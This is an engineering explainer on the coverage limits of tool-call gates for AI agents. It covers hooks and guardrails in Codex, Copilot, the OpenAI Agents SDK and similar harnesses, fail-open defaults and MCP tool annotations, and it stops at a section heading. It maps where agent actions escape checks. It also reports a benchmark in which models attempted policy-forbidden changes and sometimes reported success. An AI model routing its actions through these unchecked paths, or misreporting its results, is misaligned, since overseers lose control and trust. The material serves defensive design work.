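# Coverage limits of tool-call gating for AI agents

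## How a tool-call gate works and when it fires

A tool-call gate is a check that runs before an AI agent's action takes effect. It can allow the action, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves. Companies put these gates on agents that can delete records, send messages, move money or publish software, because mistakes in these actions are hard to undo.

The protection a gate gives depends on how well it decides and on how many of the agent's effects reach it. An effect is a change to state outside the model's context (the text the model works from), or data sent beyond the boundary that the gate's owner wants to protect. The gate's coverage is the share of a stated set of effects that passes through a check, whether or not the check decides correctly. When coverage is poor, most effects bypass even a gate that decides very well, and they don't appear in the gate's log because it lists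 only the calls that reached the gate.

### From the model's request to the effect

An agent is a language model running in a loop: it selects an action, receives the result and selects the next action. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email itself. The harness, the software around the model, does that work. It gives the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply requests, and adds the result to the conversation. A tool call is the structured text in the reply that names a tool and supplies its arguments.

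Some tools are functions inside the harness. Others are separate programs, which many agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tool servers. The protocol's *Architecture overview*, which covers the version in force before July 2026, describes the sequence. The AI application opens one connection to each server, which may run on the same machine or on someone else's. It asks each server for its list of tools and merges the lists into one registry for the model. When the model picks a tool, the application intercepts the call, sends the tool's name and arguments to the right server, and adds the result to the conversation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits and over 950 servers in Anthropic's own directory. So the people who build a harness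 may well not have written the tools it calls, and may not run them either.

In a hypothetical example, a software team has a release assistant, an agent that helps it ship new versions. The assistant has eight tools. Seven are instrumented, meaning the team has routed their calls through the gate. The team labels each of these seven tools mutating if it thinks the tool can change state outside the model, and read-only if not. To limit delays and approval requests, the gate checks only calls to tools labeled mutating.

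| Tool | What it does | Instrumented | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_docs | searches the team's documentation | yes | read-only |
| read_file | reads a file in the project | yes | read-only |
| fetch_url | requests a web page | yes | read-only |
| run_tests | runs the project's tests | yes | read-only |
| write_file | creates or changes a file | yes | mutating |
| send_email | sends a message | yes | mutating |
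| deploy | puts a version into production | yes | mutating |
| update_ticket | edits a ticket in an issue tracker, through a tool that an outside service hosts | no | none |

Suppose the team asks the assistant to tell a customer that version 4.2 is out. The model generates a call to send_email, with the customer's address, a subject line and a body as arguments. The harness looks up the tool, finds that it is instrumented and mutating, and passes the call to the gate before doing anything else. The team's policy requires approval for mail to outsiders, so the gate holds the call. A release manager reads the message and approves it, and only then does the harness contact the mail server and send data outside the company. A refusal before that point would only have wasted some of the agent's time.

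### What the gate receives and what it can return

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can gate tool calls with hooks, which are small programs of their own that run at set moments. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a hook called PreToolUse, which runs after the model has requested a tool and before the tool executes. The hook receives the tool's name and arguments, an identifier for the session, the working directory, the permission mode in force, and the path to a file that holds the conversation. Claude Code writes this file with a delay, so the latest messages may be missing when the hook runs.

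Session context matters because the same call can be harmless at one point in a session and dangerous at another. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of defences against instructions planted in what an agent reads, builds this into its definition of a monitor. A monitor there has a starting state and two functions, one for deciding and one for updating. The decision function has the form

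mdecide : Σ → Tool → Val* → Resp × Σ

where Σ is the set of states the monitor can be in and Val* is a list of argument values. In words: given its present state, a tool and the arguments, the monitor returns a response and a new state. The update function changes the state after each step the agent takes. In the simplest example the state is just the set of tools that the agent may still use, and reading from an untrusted source removes certain tools from the set. A release assistant under such a monitor could send email in the morning and lose that ability after reading a stranger's web page.

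MCP now does less to supply that history, because the protocol has been stateless at its own layer since July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a remote server that used to need all of a session's requests routed to the same place can now sit behind an ordinary load balancer. A gate at the network gateway therefore seems unable to rely on the protocol to connect a call with earlier ones, so the harness or the operator would have to pass along an identifier for that purpose.

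The gate returns its decision to the harness. If the gate refuses the call, the harness does not run the tool and gives the model the reason in place of a result, so the agent can try something else. If the gate allows the call, it proceeds. A Claude Code hook can also return no decision, which does not count as approval and leaves the call to the product's ordinary permission rules. Some products also let the gate rewrite the call's arguments. Anthropic documents this for its kit for building agents, and GitHub documents it for its command-line hooks.

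The remaining option is to hold a call for approval, which cloud providers recommend for risky cases. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* advises operators to authorise every tool call against a written policy before execution, outside the agent's own reasoning, and to hold high-risk mutating operations for human approval. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor at the boundary of the machine the agent runs on, also makes a theoretical argument for holding. It observes that a check often cannot tell whether an effect is authorised, because that depends on where data came from and what the user intended. A monitor that can only allow or block must therefore err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. One that can also hold an effect and release it later can enforce strictly more properties. Holding requires a staging area, and the agent must be told when an effect is finally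 refused, because otherwise it will continue as though the effect had happened.

A log can record the same inputs as a gate, but it cannot stop the call. Claude Code has a PostToolUse hook that runs after a call succeeds. It can send the model a warning, but the tool has already run. GitHub's equivalent can, in some configurations, replace the result that the model reads. That may change what the agent does next, but it does not undo a completed action such as sending an email. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks the requests coding agents' programs make to the operating system, makes the same distinction between mediating an action and observing it to react afterwards.

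### The older standard: the reference monitor

Security engineers worked out the requirements for such a check long before AI agents existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might be a hostile programmer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a panel's solution, the reference monitor, in which the system checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user or program may do. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

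In Anderson's example of a failure, the hardware of the HIS 635 reliably confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read from or write to devices, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III could not itself serve as the reference monitor because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

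The report also states that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis. For the release assistant, this rule makes the outside service that runs update_ticket part of the team's security apparatus, although the team can neither inspect nor change it.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included the always-invoked requirement in a list of eight design principles under the name complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They were also wary of designs that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because the authority may have changed since. *AgentBouncer* reuses decisions for the rest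 of an agent's run and sometimes extends a permission from one resource to everything beneath a common ancestor. This may be a sensible tradeoff for speed, but under complete mediation designers should justify it.

Current tool-call gates borrow the vocabulary of reference monitors, and the more careful ones state the conditions under which it applies. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, places a reference monitor in front of tool calls and has machine-checked proofs for the monitor's core. The proofs depend on conditions outside that core, namely that nobody modifies the monitor or the path by which calls reach their tools, and that the application correctly describes each tool's effects, classifies sources and issues approvals. If an attacker has altered the company's address book, for example, the monitor can apply its rule correctly and still let a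 message go to the wrong person.

Under fail-safe defaults, another of the 1975 principles, a system should grant access only for a positive reason, so that a fault in the mechanism tends to deny access. Many gates instead allow the call when they fail. When a Claude Code hook crashes or prints output that the program cannot parse, the tool call normally goes ahead, unless the user has configured that hook to block on failure. An operator who sees a hook in the configuration file therefore knows that the harness will try to run a check, but not that every call will be checked before it proceeds.

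### Three conditions for a check

Complete mediation is all or nothing, and most deployed gates fall somewhere short of it. To say how far short, start with a stated set of effects, for example everything that the release assistant changes or sends out in a month, and take one effect e from that set. The gate fires on e, meaning that its check runs, only if three conditions hold:

- R(e): the effect is visible in a call, in the sense that the tool name and arguments of some tool call show it.
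- I(e): the tool in that call is instrumented.
- M(e): the harness classes that call as mutating.

Coverage is the probability that all three hold for an effect drawn at random from the set, and the chain rule of probability splits it into factors:

coverage = P(R) × P(I given R) × P(M given R and I)

P(R) is the share of effects that appear in a tool call. P(I given R) is the share of those effects whose tool is connected to the gate. P(M given R and I) is the share of effects meeting both conditions that the harness classifies as mutating. The formula does not require the conditions to be independent, because each factor is calculated only over the effects that met the earlier conditions.

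Coverage is the product of three factors, so if each were 0.9, coverage would be 0.73 and more than a quarter of effects would happen unchecked. Improving one factor cannot raise coverage above the product of the others. Even with perfect labels, which make the last factor 1, coverage is at most P(R) × P(I given R). If half the effects never appear in a call, coverage cannot exceed half, however good the wiring and labels are.

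The email to the customer met all three conditions because the address was in the arguments, send_email is instrumented, and the tool is labeled as mutating. The gate misses effects that fail any of these conditions.

The assistant calls write_file to add a line to a settings file. The gate fires, finds nothing wrong with the edit and allows it. That night a scheduled job reads the file and, because of the new line, sends a notice to four thousand customers. The gate checked the edit but not the notices, because neither the tool name nor the arguments showed them, so R fails for that effect. *Kairos* makes the general point that a monitor at the layer where the harness dispatches tools covers only the actions that an agent declares.

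Next, the assistant closes a customer's complaint with update_ticket. The call specifies the ticket and the new status, so R holds. But the outside service executes the call, and the team never connected that tool to its gate, so no check runs and I fails.

In the last example, the assistant uses fetch_url to look at a page on the company's build server, and the server starts a new build whenever anyone requests that page. The address in the arguments identifies the page as the one that starts builds, and fetch_url is instrumented, so a check that read the address could have caught the call. No check read it, because the tool is labeled read-only, so R and I hold but M fails.

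Filters of this kind are common in real products. In the worked example in Anthropic's hooks reference, a user wants to block destructive commands in Bash, the program Claude Code uses to run text commands on the computer. The configuration has a matcher that selects calls to the Bash tool and a condition that selects commands beginning with rm, the command that deletes files. If both match, Claude Code starts a script that checks for the form of rm that deletes whole folders without asking, and refuses the call if it finds it. Otherwise, Claude Code skips the hook and the call proceeds to any other permission rules that apply. The filter avoids starting a script for every harmless command, but whoever wrote it has decided in advance that the script won't check the excluded calls, usually without looking at any of them.

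### What gates achieve on the calls they check

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured the effect of tool-call checks in a simulated airline service desk from the benchmark τ²-bench. The agent has tools for changing bookings and a written policy about when it may use them, but the tools do not enforce the policy. For example, the cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the policy forbids cancelling that fare. No error appears, and the agent may report success. Of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 78% left the final database wrong without producing a tool error.

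Their gate is a function of three inputs,

g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}

so it reads the live booking database as well as the call. It makes no changes and consults no other model. When it rejects a call, the agent receives a structured reason and can plan again. There are four such gates, each encoding one rule. The comparison ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates, on otherwise identical code, while another model played the customer.

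With the gate, successful trials rose from 74 of 250 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). Repeating the experiment with fifteen new random seeds per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose more, from 8.0% to 26.0%. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Gated runs succeeded 16 times out of 16 on this task, and ungated runs at most once. The gate looks up the booking, so the false information does not affect its decision.

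The gain also came mostly from tasks where a gate fired, as we would expect if the gates caused it. Reddy and colleagues say a gate fires only when it rejects a call, which is a narrower definition than the one above. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 tasks with at least one rejection and by 5.0 points on the other 24, where the confidence interval includes zero. Weighted by the number of tasks, the 26 account for about 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall.

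The four gates varied widely. To audit them, the researchers pooled the rejected calls across runs and compared each one with the benchmark's reference solution. A rejection counted as correct if the reference solution did not include that call.

| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancellation_eligibility | cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flight rules forbid | 161 | 161 (100%) |
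| must_read_before_write | changes to a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| baggage_allowance | baggage changes that misprice or remove bags against policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| passenger_count | changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation gate provided nearly all the benefit. In a test that removed one gate at a time from a larger set of five, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, and because its errors were deterministic, it would block the same legitimate request every time. A coverage measure would count all four gates equally.

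A correct refusal does not guarantee that the agent completes the task, either. On one task, the agent failed all five trials because it kept running into the same refusal from the gates. Gates also add little where tools already enforce their own rules. In the benchmark's retail domain, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 trials without gates and 37 with them. The difference is within the noise, and the researchers attribute it largely to a bug that blocked corrected retries. On a separate function-calling test with 200 entries, the gate rejected no calls.

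With a stronger model, gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, and the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of 250 trials, so that model also attempted forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues treat this result as suggestive only, because they did not repeat the run and the interval for the gain ranges from 0.4 to 20.8 points. They also acknowledge that they wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same set of tasks, and that all the positive results come from the airline domain. They did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt, and part of the recovery may come from the explanation given with a refusal.

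They also describe the block on a forbidden change as deterministic, but if a gate's code raises an error, the harness records the error and lets the call through. They chose this to avoid false refusals caused by bugs. That is reasonable for a booking benchmark, but it would be a poor default for deploy or send_email.

In the experiment, the harness intercepted every tool call the agent proposed, and the score depended on the final state of a simulated environment that those calls acted on. The airline desk had no hosted tool outside the dispatcher and no nightly job acting on what the agent left behind, so R and I, as defined above, held more or less by construction. The 12-point gain is therefore the benefit of gates when the calls that matter reach them. A deployed agent can get that benefit only on the part of its activity where this is also true.

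## Tools and calls the gate is not attached to

A product team has to connect its own tools to the gate, and keep them connected as developers add, rename and replace tools. Calls to a tool that isn't connected run unchecked, as they do with update_ticket. Even when the gate is connected correctly, the check may crash, time out or never start, and the harness must then handle the call without a result from the check.

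### Three ways to connect a tool to a gate

A team can wrap each function separately, with a wrapper that calls the function only if a check allows it. Because the wrapper is attached to the function, it still applies if the name changes from deploy to ship_release. But suppose a developer adds a ninth tool, rollback, which puts an older version back into production, and forgets the wrapper. The harness offers rollback to the model like any other tool, and calls to it run unchecked without raising an error. The gap lasts until someone compares the list of tools with the list of wrappers.

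A hook that matches tool names does not modify the functions behind them. The harness raises an event before each call, and a pattern determines which events start the check. In an example from Anthropic, the pattern "Write|Edit" makes a hook run only for tools that write files, whereas a hook with no pattern runs for every event of its type. When the pattern lists tools by name, the rollback tool goes unchecked because it is not on the list. Renaming the deploy tool also removes its check, even though the gate has not changed.

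Mistral's *Hooks*, the documentation for its coding agent Vibe, warns that commands the agent starts in the background go through a tool called process_start instead of bash, so a guard on shell commands must match both names. GitHub's agent, Copilot, translates tool names for hooks written in Claude Code's format, so a pattern for "Edit" also matches Copilot's three editing tools, which have different names. If a hook's pattern is not a valid regular expression, Copilot skips the hook and prints a warning.

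The hook also has to exist where the agent runs. Copilot runs both locally and in GitHub's cloud. On developers' machines, an administrator can install policy hooks that users cannot disable. GitHub does not support policy hooks in the cloud, where by default a job loads only the hook files in the project's repository. A company that installed its gate as machine-wide policy therefore has no gate on cloud jobs unless it also adds one to each repository.

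The third method is a registry, a table of every tool the model can use. The harness looks up the tool there, passes the call to the gate and then runs it. A developer who adds rollback must register it before the agent can use it, and registration puts it behind the gate. The main advantage of a registry is that if the developer forgets this step, the agent cannot call rollback at all, instead of calling it unchecked. Somebody will probably notice the first time they need it. If deploy is renamed ship_release, it stays behind the gate, but a rule written for the old name may no longer match, in which case the gate's default applies.

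### What the OpenAI Agents SDK's guardrails cover

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a kit for building agents in Python or JavaScript, attaches tool guardrails to individual functions. A guardrail that runs before the tool can allow the call, reject it with a message for the model, or stop the run with an error. In the JavaScript version, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, these guardrails apply only to function tools that the developer creates with the kit's tool() function. They do not cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer's screen, running shell commands and editing files.

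Hosted tools, such as web search, run on OpenAI's servers, so the developer's code can't check a call before it runs unless the service provides a way to. The harness does handle calls to the built-in shell tool before they run, so leaving that tool outside the gate is a design choice. This leaves a large gap in coverage, since a shell command can do most of what the developer's guarded functions do.

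In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another, which takes over. An agent used as a tool instead receives a request and returns an answer to the agent that called it. SkillShield's *The Guardrail Model*, a third-party account of the Python version, reports that handoffs run through a separate pipeline and that the function for turning an agent into a tool has no guardrail options. The call to an agent used as a tool is therefore unguarded, but that agent's own function tools keep any guardrails the developer attached to them. For example, a guarded send_email remains guarded when that agent calls it.

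The kit also has guardrails for whole agents, but they don't reliably catch what the tool guardrails miss. An input guardrail checks the user's request, but it runs only for the first agent in a workflow. If a reception agent hands a customer to a refunds agent, the refunds agent's input guardrail does not run. By default, an input guardrail also runs in parallel with the model, and OpenAI notes that the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail is triggered. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore tells developers who need a check on every custom tool call to put it next to the tool that causes the side effect.

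Buying a better check does not extend the guardrail pipeline to more tools or calls. Arcjet, a security company, sells policy checks for OpenAI's Agents SDK, and its Python adapter adds an entry to a tool's list of input guardrails. According to Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, the adapters do not cover hosted tools, MCP, agents used as tools, or the computer and shell tools. In a separate comparison based on OpenAI's documentation as of 25 September 2026, Arcjet also lists handoffs as excluded.

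Approvals are a separate mechanism and cover a different set of tools. According to OpenAI's *Human in the loop*, developers can require approval for function tools, agents used as tools, the shell tool, the file-editing tool, and both local and hosted MCP tools. When a tool needs approval, the kit records an interruption instead of running it, and gives the application a list of pending calls and a saved state. The application approves or rejects each call and resumes the run from that state, possibly much later.

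| What the agent uses | Tool guardrail | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Function the developer wrote | yes | yes |
| Built-in shell and file-editing tools | no | yes |
| Built-in computer-operating tool | no | not listed |
| Hosted MCP tools | no | yes |
| Other hosted tools, such as web search | no | not listed |
| Another agent, called as a tool | no | yes |
| Handoff to another agent | no | not listed |

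The table combines the documentation for the two languages, so a developer should confirm each row for the version in use. It still shows that having guardrails does not by itself mean the SDK can hold a shell command for review. Tool guardrails do not cover shell commands, but a developer could apply an automatic rule to them through approvals, which OpenAI lets either a person or a policy decide. The developer has to turn on each mechanism separately for each tool, so neither catches a rollback call unless someone has turned it on for that tool.

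### How Codex's hook coverage changed during 2026

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses hooks that match names. Its history shows that a pattern that matches everything may still miss calls, because it can only match events that the harness raises. Codex's pre-execution hook, PreToolUse, appeared in version 0.117.0. At the end of March, *Codex CLI PreToolUse & PostToolUse Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) described it as wrapping the Bash commands that the agent runs.

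At that stage, Codex's own editing tool, apply_patch, raised no event when it edited a file, so even a hook for all tools did not run. Someone filed an issue about this on 3 April. According to *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI fixed it, and version 0.124 later that month extended the hook to MCP calls.

Until May, each handler, the code that runs one tool, had to connect itself to the hooks. The OpenAI developer abhinav-oai (2026) observed in *Default function tools into tool hooks* that this made coverage easy to miss whenever someone added a tool. OpenAI merged the developer's change on 23 May. It connects the hooks in the code shared by all ordinary local function tools, so new ones get the hooks by default. Hosted tools still don't get the hooks. Two local tools opt out: the wait tool in Codex's code mode and write_stdin, which sends input to a running program.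 The change also lets hooks refer to spawn_agent, the tool for starting a sub-agent, as Agent, because users' existing configurations might contain that name.

With this change, Codex mostly relies on a registry instead of wiring the gate to each tool separately. Previously, if a developer forgot to add the gate, the tool went unchecked. Now a developer has to opt a local function tool out deliberately, and reviewers can search the code for exceptions.

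OpenAI's official documentation page, *Hooks*, described narrower coverage in late May 2026. It listed Bash, apply_patch and MCP calls as covered. Interception was incomplete for unified_exec, a newer way of running shell commands that lets the agent exchange input and output with a running program. The hook did not intercept web search or other tools that are neither shell nor MCP tools. This last limit doesn't quite match the change merged a few days earlier, perhaps because the page described the released version or had not yet been updated. Version 0.148.0 was out by late August, so an operator needs to check the list against the version in use.

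The page describes the hook as a guardrail, not a "complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another supported tool. A rule attached to one tool therefore protects a resource only if the other tools that can reach the resource have the rule too.

A small open-source project wanted to stop coding agents from reading certain files. serpro69's *ADR 0005*, the project's record of the decision, notes that the Codex hook could check shell commands but not the read_file tool. The maintainers decided to enforce the rule by hook where they could and to instruct the model to follow it everywhere else. They documented the gap and acknowledged that where the rule was only an instruction, a conflicting instruction planted in something the agent reads could defeat it. They also asserted that models usually follow instructions like theirs, but gave no measurements.

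According to the record's 26 April update, Codex by then supported hooks for apply_patch and MCP, but the project still had to add patterns and scripts for them. When a vendor extends coverage, installed gates do not change until each user edits the configuration.

### One registry for every tool: Metis

*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a harness designed around a registry from the start. The harness looks up built-in tools, plugin tools and MCP tools in one registry before running them. Calls that a person approves interactively and calls in unattended runs reach the same gate. A tool that runs a sequence of shell commands sends each command through the gate's permission check for Bash.

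Sub-agents receive a copy of the gate with the same rules, but without the parent's remembered decisions. They also see a reduced set of tools:

T_child = (T_p ∩ T_r ∩ T_c) \ D_r

Here T_p is the set of tools the parent can see, T_r is the allowlist in the sub-agent's profile, T_c is the allowlist in the call that starts the sub-agent, and D_r is the profile's denylist. A sub-agent can therefore never see a tool that its parent cannot. However, an allowlist that the developer omits imposes no restriction, so a sub-agent with no allowlist or denylist can see every tool its parent can.

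Commercial products differ in how they apply hooks to sub-agents. In Mistral's Vibe, sub-agents inherit the parent's hooks. According to GitHub, Copilot hooks can fire inside a sub-agent and receive its identifier, but a hook on the sub-agent start event cannot block the start, and the built-in general-purpose sub-agent does not raise that event. An operator who wants to control delegation in Copilot has to attach a hook to the tool that starts sub-agents.

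Limited evidence suggests that Metis closes these routes. Yu tested five ways to change state: a built-in write, Bash, an alias, an MCP tool and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. Each had one authorised and one unauthorised case, and the gate decided all ten correctly. The test checked only the gate's decisions and never executed the tools, so it does not show that every real execution waits for the gate's decision.

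A second test compared a sub-agent that had the copied gate and the reduced tool list with one that had neither. The protections blocked the unauthorised effect and hid all five tools the sub-agent should not have had. Without them, the effect occurred and the sub-agent could see all five. Because Yu removed both protections together and ran only one case per condition, we cannot tell how much each contributes. Yu has not yet released the materials needed to repeat the tests.

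Yu also states what the gate does not cover. Metis relies on each tool to declare its permission needs correctly, and does not protect against a tool with hidden side effects or a compromised host. External services must also be trusted, because the gate can check the call to a ticketing service but not what the service then does. Sub-agents share the host with their parent and may share its network access, so giving them a copy of the gate does not isolate them. A companion program outside the main process controls the mouse and keyboard, with a second gate that checks which application is in front. This gate can reuse its last reading for 250 milliseconds, during which the front application may change.

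For the release assistant, a registry like this would have caught the forgotten rollback tool. It would also have put the call to update_ticket through the gate, if the harness makes that call itself. A local registry cannot intercept calls that the model's provider makes from its own servers, as with a hosted tool.

### When the gate is attached but does not decide

When a gate's check cannot reach a decision, the gate fails open if the call proceeds and fails closed if the harness refuses the call. Mistral lets the user choose between these for each hook with a setting called strict. By default, strict is false, and a hook that crashes, exceeds its time limit or returns unreadable output produces a warning while the call continues to the usual permission step. If strict is true, the harness refuses the call after any of these failures.

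GitHub makes the outcome depend on how the hook fails:

| Hook before a tool call | Crash | Timeout | Unreadable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, hook that runs a command | refuses | continues | continues |
| Vibe, strict = false | continues | continues | continues |
| Vibe, strict = true | refuses | refuses | refuses |

In Copilot, hooks fail open when they time out, even an administrator's policy hooks, so that a slow or unreachable hook does not silently block people's work. Hooks that call a web address also fail open on network errors. Failing open means that the tool call goes on to the normal permission rules, which may still require the user's approval on a developer's machine. In the cloud version, the agent has every tool permission in advance, so a timeout appears to amount to approval.

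When a gate fails open, the action goes ahead unchecked. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes a hook that was supposed to stop the agent from publishing code. The hook ran and tried to block the command, but its reply was malformed, and Cursor let the command through. Someone replying in the thread agreed that failing open is the wrong default for security hooks. Cursor documents the same default for crashes, where one exit code blocks the action and any other error code lets it proceed.

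Users can lose working time when a hook fails closed. *Agent Shell hard-locks*, another report on that forum, from July 2026, describes a user who had set a hook to do this. An internal error in Cursor prevented the hook from starting, so Cursor blocked the agent's shell commands, even though the user's script was sound. The agent could still change things because its tools for writing files and calling MCP servers kept working. Users who go through this a few times may well turn the setting off.

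Some developers reject failing closed on principle. cdot65's *Design Decisions* describes hooks that send prompts and responses to an outside scanning service. The hooks let everything through on any error, so that infrastructure trouble never stops a developer's work. Such errors include an unreachable service and an open circuit breaker, which stops requests to the service after repeated failures. An outage therefore disables scanning for all prompts at once, which a monthly average failure rate would not show.

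The right choice depends on the tool. Take a call that the gate failed to decide, and let p be the probability that a working gate would have refused it, L the loss if it runs wrongly, and D the cost of blocking it when it was legitimate. Failing closed is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × D

If p is 1%, failing closed is the better choice once the loss from a bad call is more than 99 times the loss from an interruption. A mistaken deploy or a confidential email to the wrong customer could easily exceed that threshold, while a search of the team's own documentation rarely would. The estimate of p should also be higher than the ordinary refusal rate if the calls that break the check tend to be unusual. For cybersecurity agents, where the stakes are high, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable.

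Metis blocks calls when some checks fail and allows them when others do. Its gate for mouse and keyboard input refuses a call if it cannot identify the application in front. When the user has chosen to bypass permissions, the fixed safety checks still run, but an error in the additional classifier lets the call through, which Yu documents as a deliberate limit.

A hook can also leave calls unchecked because it isn't running. Codex runs a user's hook only after the user has reviewed and trusted its exact definition, and any change to the definition suspends the hook until someone reviews it again. This protects users from hooks that a stranger slipped into a project. But when a team edits a definition to tighten a rule, neither the old rule nor the new one applies until the review, although Codex prints a warning at startup.

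A hook may also return an answer that the product does not accept. OpenAI's documentation in late May 2026 said that if a Codex hook returned "ask", meaning that a person should decide, Codex recorded an error and continued the tool call. Copilot's cloud version treats "ask" as a refusal because no person is available to decide. The same script can therefore block a tool call in Copilot's cloud version but allow it in Codex.

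A call can also go ungated because of timing. Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, reports that users can now mark any command hook as asynchronous, so that the agent continues without waiting for it. This suits logging, but it means that a hook that runs before a tool call can no longer block the call.

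## Deciding which tools count as mutating

Even when every tool is connected, the release assistant's gate skips calls to tools labelled read-only, so its coverage also depends on how well the team labels the tools.

### The case for skipping reads

Agents usually read far more often than they write. Before the assistant drafts a note to customers, it might search the documentation five times, open thirty files and run the tests twice. If the release manager had to approve all 37 calls, the work would stop whenever she left her desk. By the time the assistant tried to call send_email, she would probably be approving requests without reading them.

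AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* gives database writes, outbound emails and financial transactions as examples of operations that need human review. Read operations must still pass AWS's automatic policy check.

Automatic checks are much faster than human ones. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, timed a rule-based check for coding agents at a median of 67.6 milliseconds per call, most of it spent starting a process. Running it on all 37 calls would add about two and a half seconds. The team therefore has a good reason to exempt reads from human review, but a much weaker reason to exempt them from automatic checks.

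GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature, divides tools into read, write and delete. By default, read tools run without asking the user, while write and delete tools show a card to approve or reject. The separate delete category makes it easy for an administrator to see which tools to block outright, and blocked tools are not visible to the agent. The documentation also states that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. This seems to conflict with the default of asking about writes, unless it refers to tools that have no category. It is safer to test a newly added write tool before relying on either default.

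### What the MCP annotations mean

A team can label its own tools by reading their code, but for tools on other people's MCP servers, it has to start from what the server declares. Since March 2025, MCP has let a server attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool.

| Annotation | Question | Default if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
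| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they destroy something rather than only add to it? | yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | no |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, such as web pages? | yes |

A tool that adds a comment to a ticket is neither read-only nor destructive. A tool that deletes a record by its number is destructive but may well be idempotent, since deleting the record again changes nothing further. The destructiveHint annotation has no meaning for a read-only tool.

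The outside service that hosts update_ticket supplies no annotations, so a harness that follows the defaults would treat the tool as able to change and destroy things.

The server's author sets these values, and the client cannot verify them. A March post on the annotations describes the argument this caused (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. They settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

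That position still holds. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the 28 July specification revision, makes annotations optional and says clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for the C# development kit, tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. According to the March post, most clients in practice trust a server because the user installed it.

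A gate can accept any server's hint that a tool is dangerous, and require a trusted source only for hints that a tool is safe. A harmless tool wrongly declared destructive only leads to an unnecessary question for the user, whereas a deletion tool wrongly declared read-only runs without a check.

Many tools have no annotations. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the declarations of 98,291 tools on 4,838 remote servers in the official registry and found that 26.0% had none. A single publisher accounts for 45% of the tools and fills in all four annotation fields on every one. Without that publisher, the share of tools with no annotations rises to 47.2%.

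Servers that run on the user's own machine look worse. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 of them at random and got 195 to start. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% carried no annotations. Among the 195 servers, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so an operator can usually tell from one look at a server whether its hints will be useful to the gate.

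Even where the fields are present, they often carry little information about risk. Trofimov and Novikov found destructiveHint on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the value meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had an applicable value, and 3.1% were declared destructive. They didn't call any tools in their census, so they couldn't check how many of these declarations are true.

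A correct hint also has no effect unless the host, the application that calls the tool, acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default path of an MCP call through the source code of 41 open-source hosts and agent-building kits. In 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing. Most had no approval step, and the rest prompted for approval with or without the hint. Only Codex based its decision on a rule about destructiveness. The code editor VS Code prompts for approval by default but skips tools marked read-only.

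The researchers then ran a test server whose delete_note tool was annotated as destructive. One coding agent and four agent-building kits deleted the note without asking for approval. Codex and another coding agent, Crush, showed an approval dialog when run interactively.

### Where a two-way label fails

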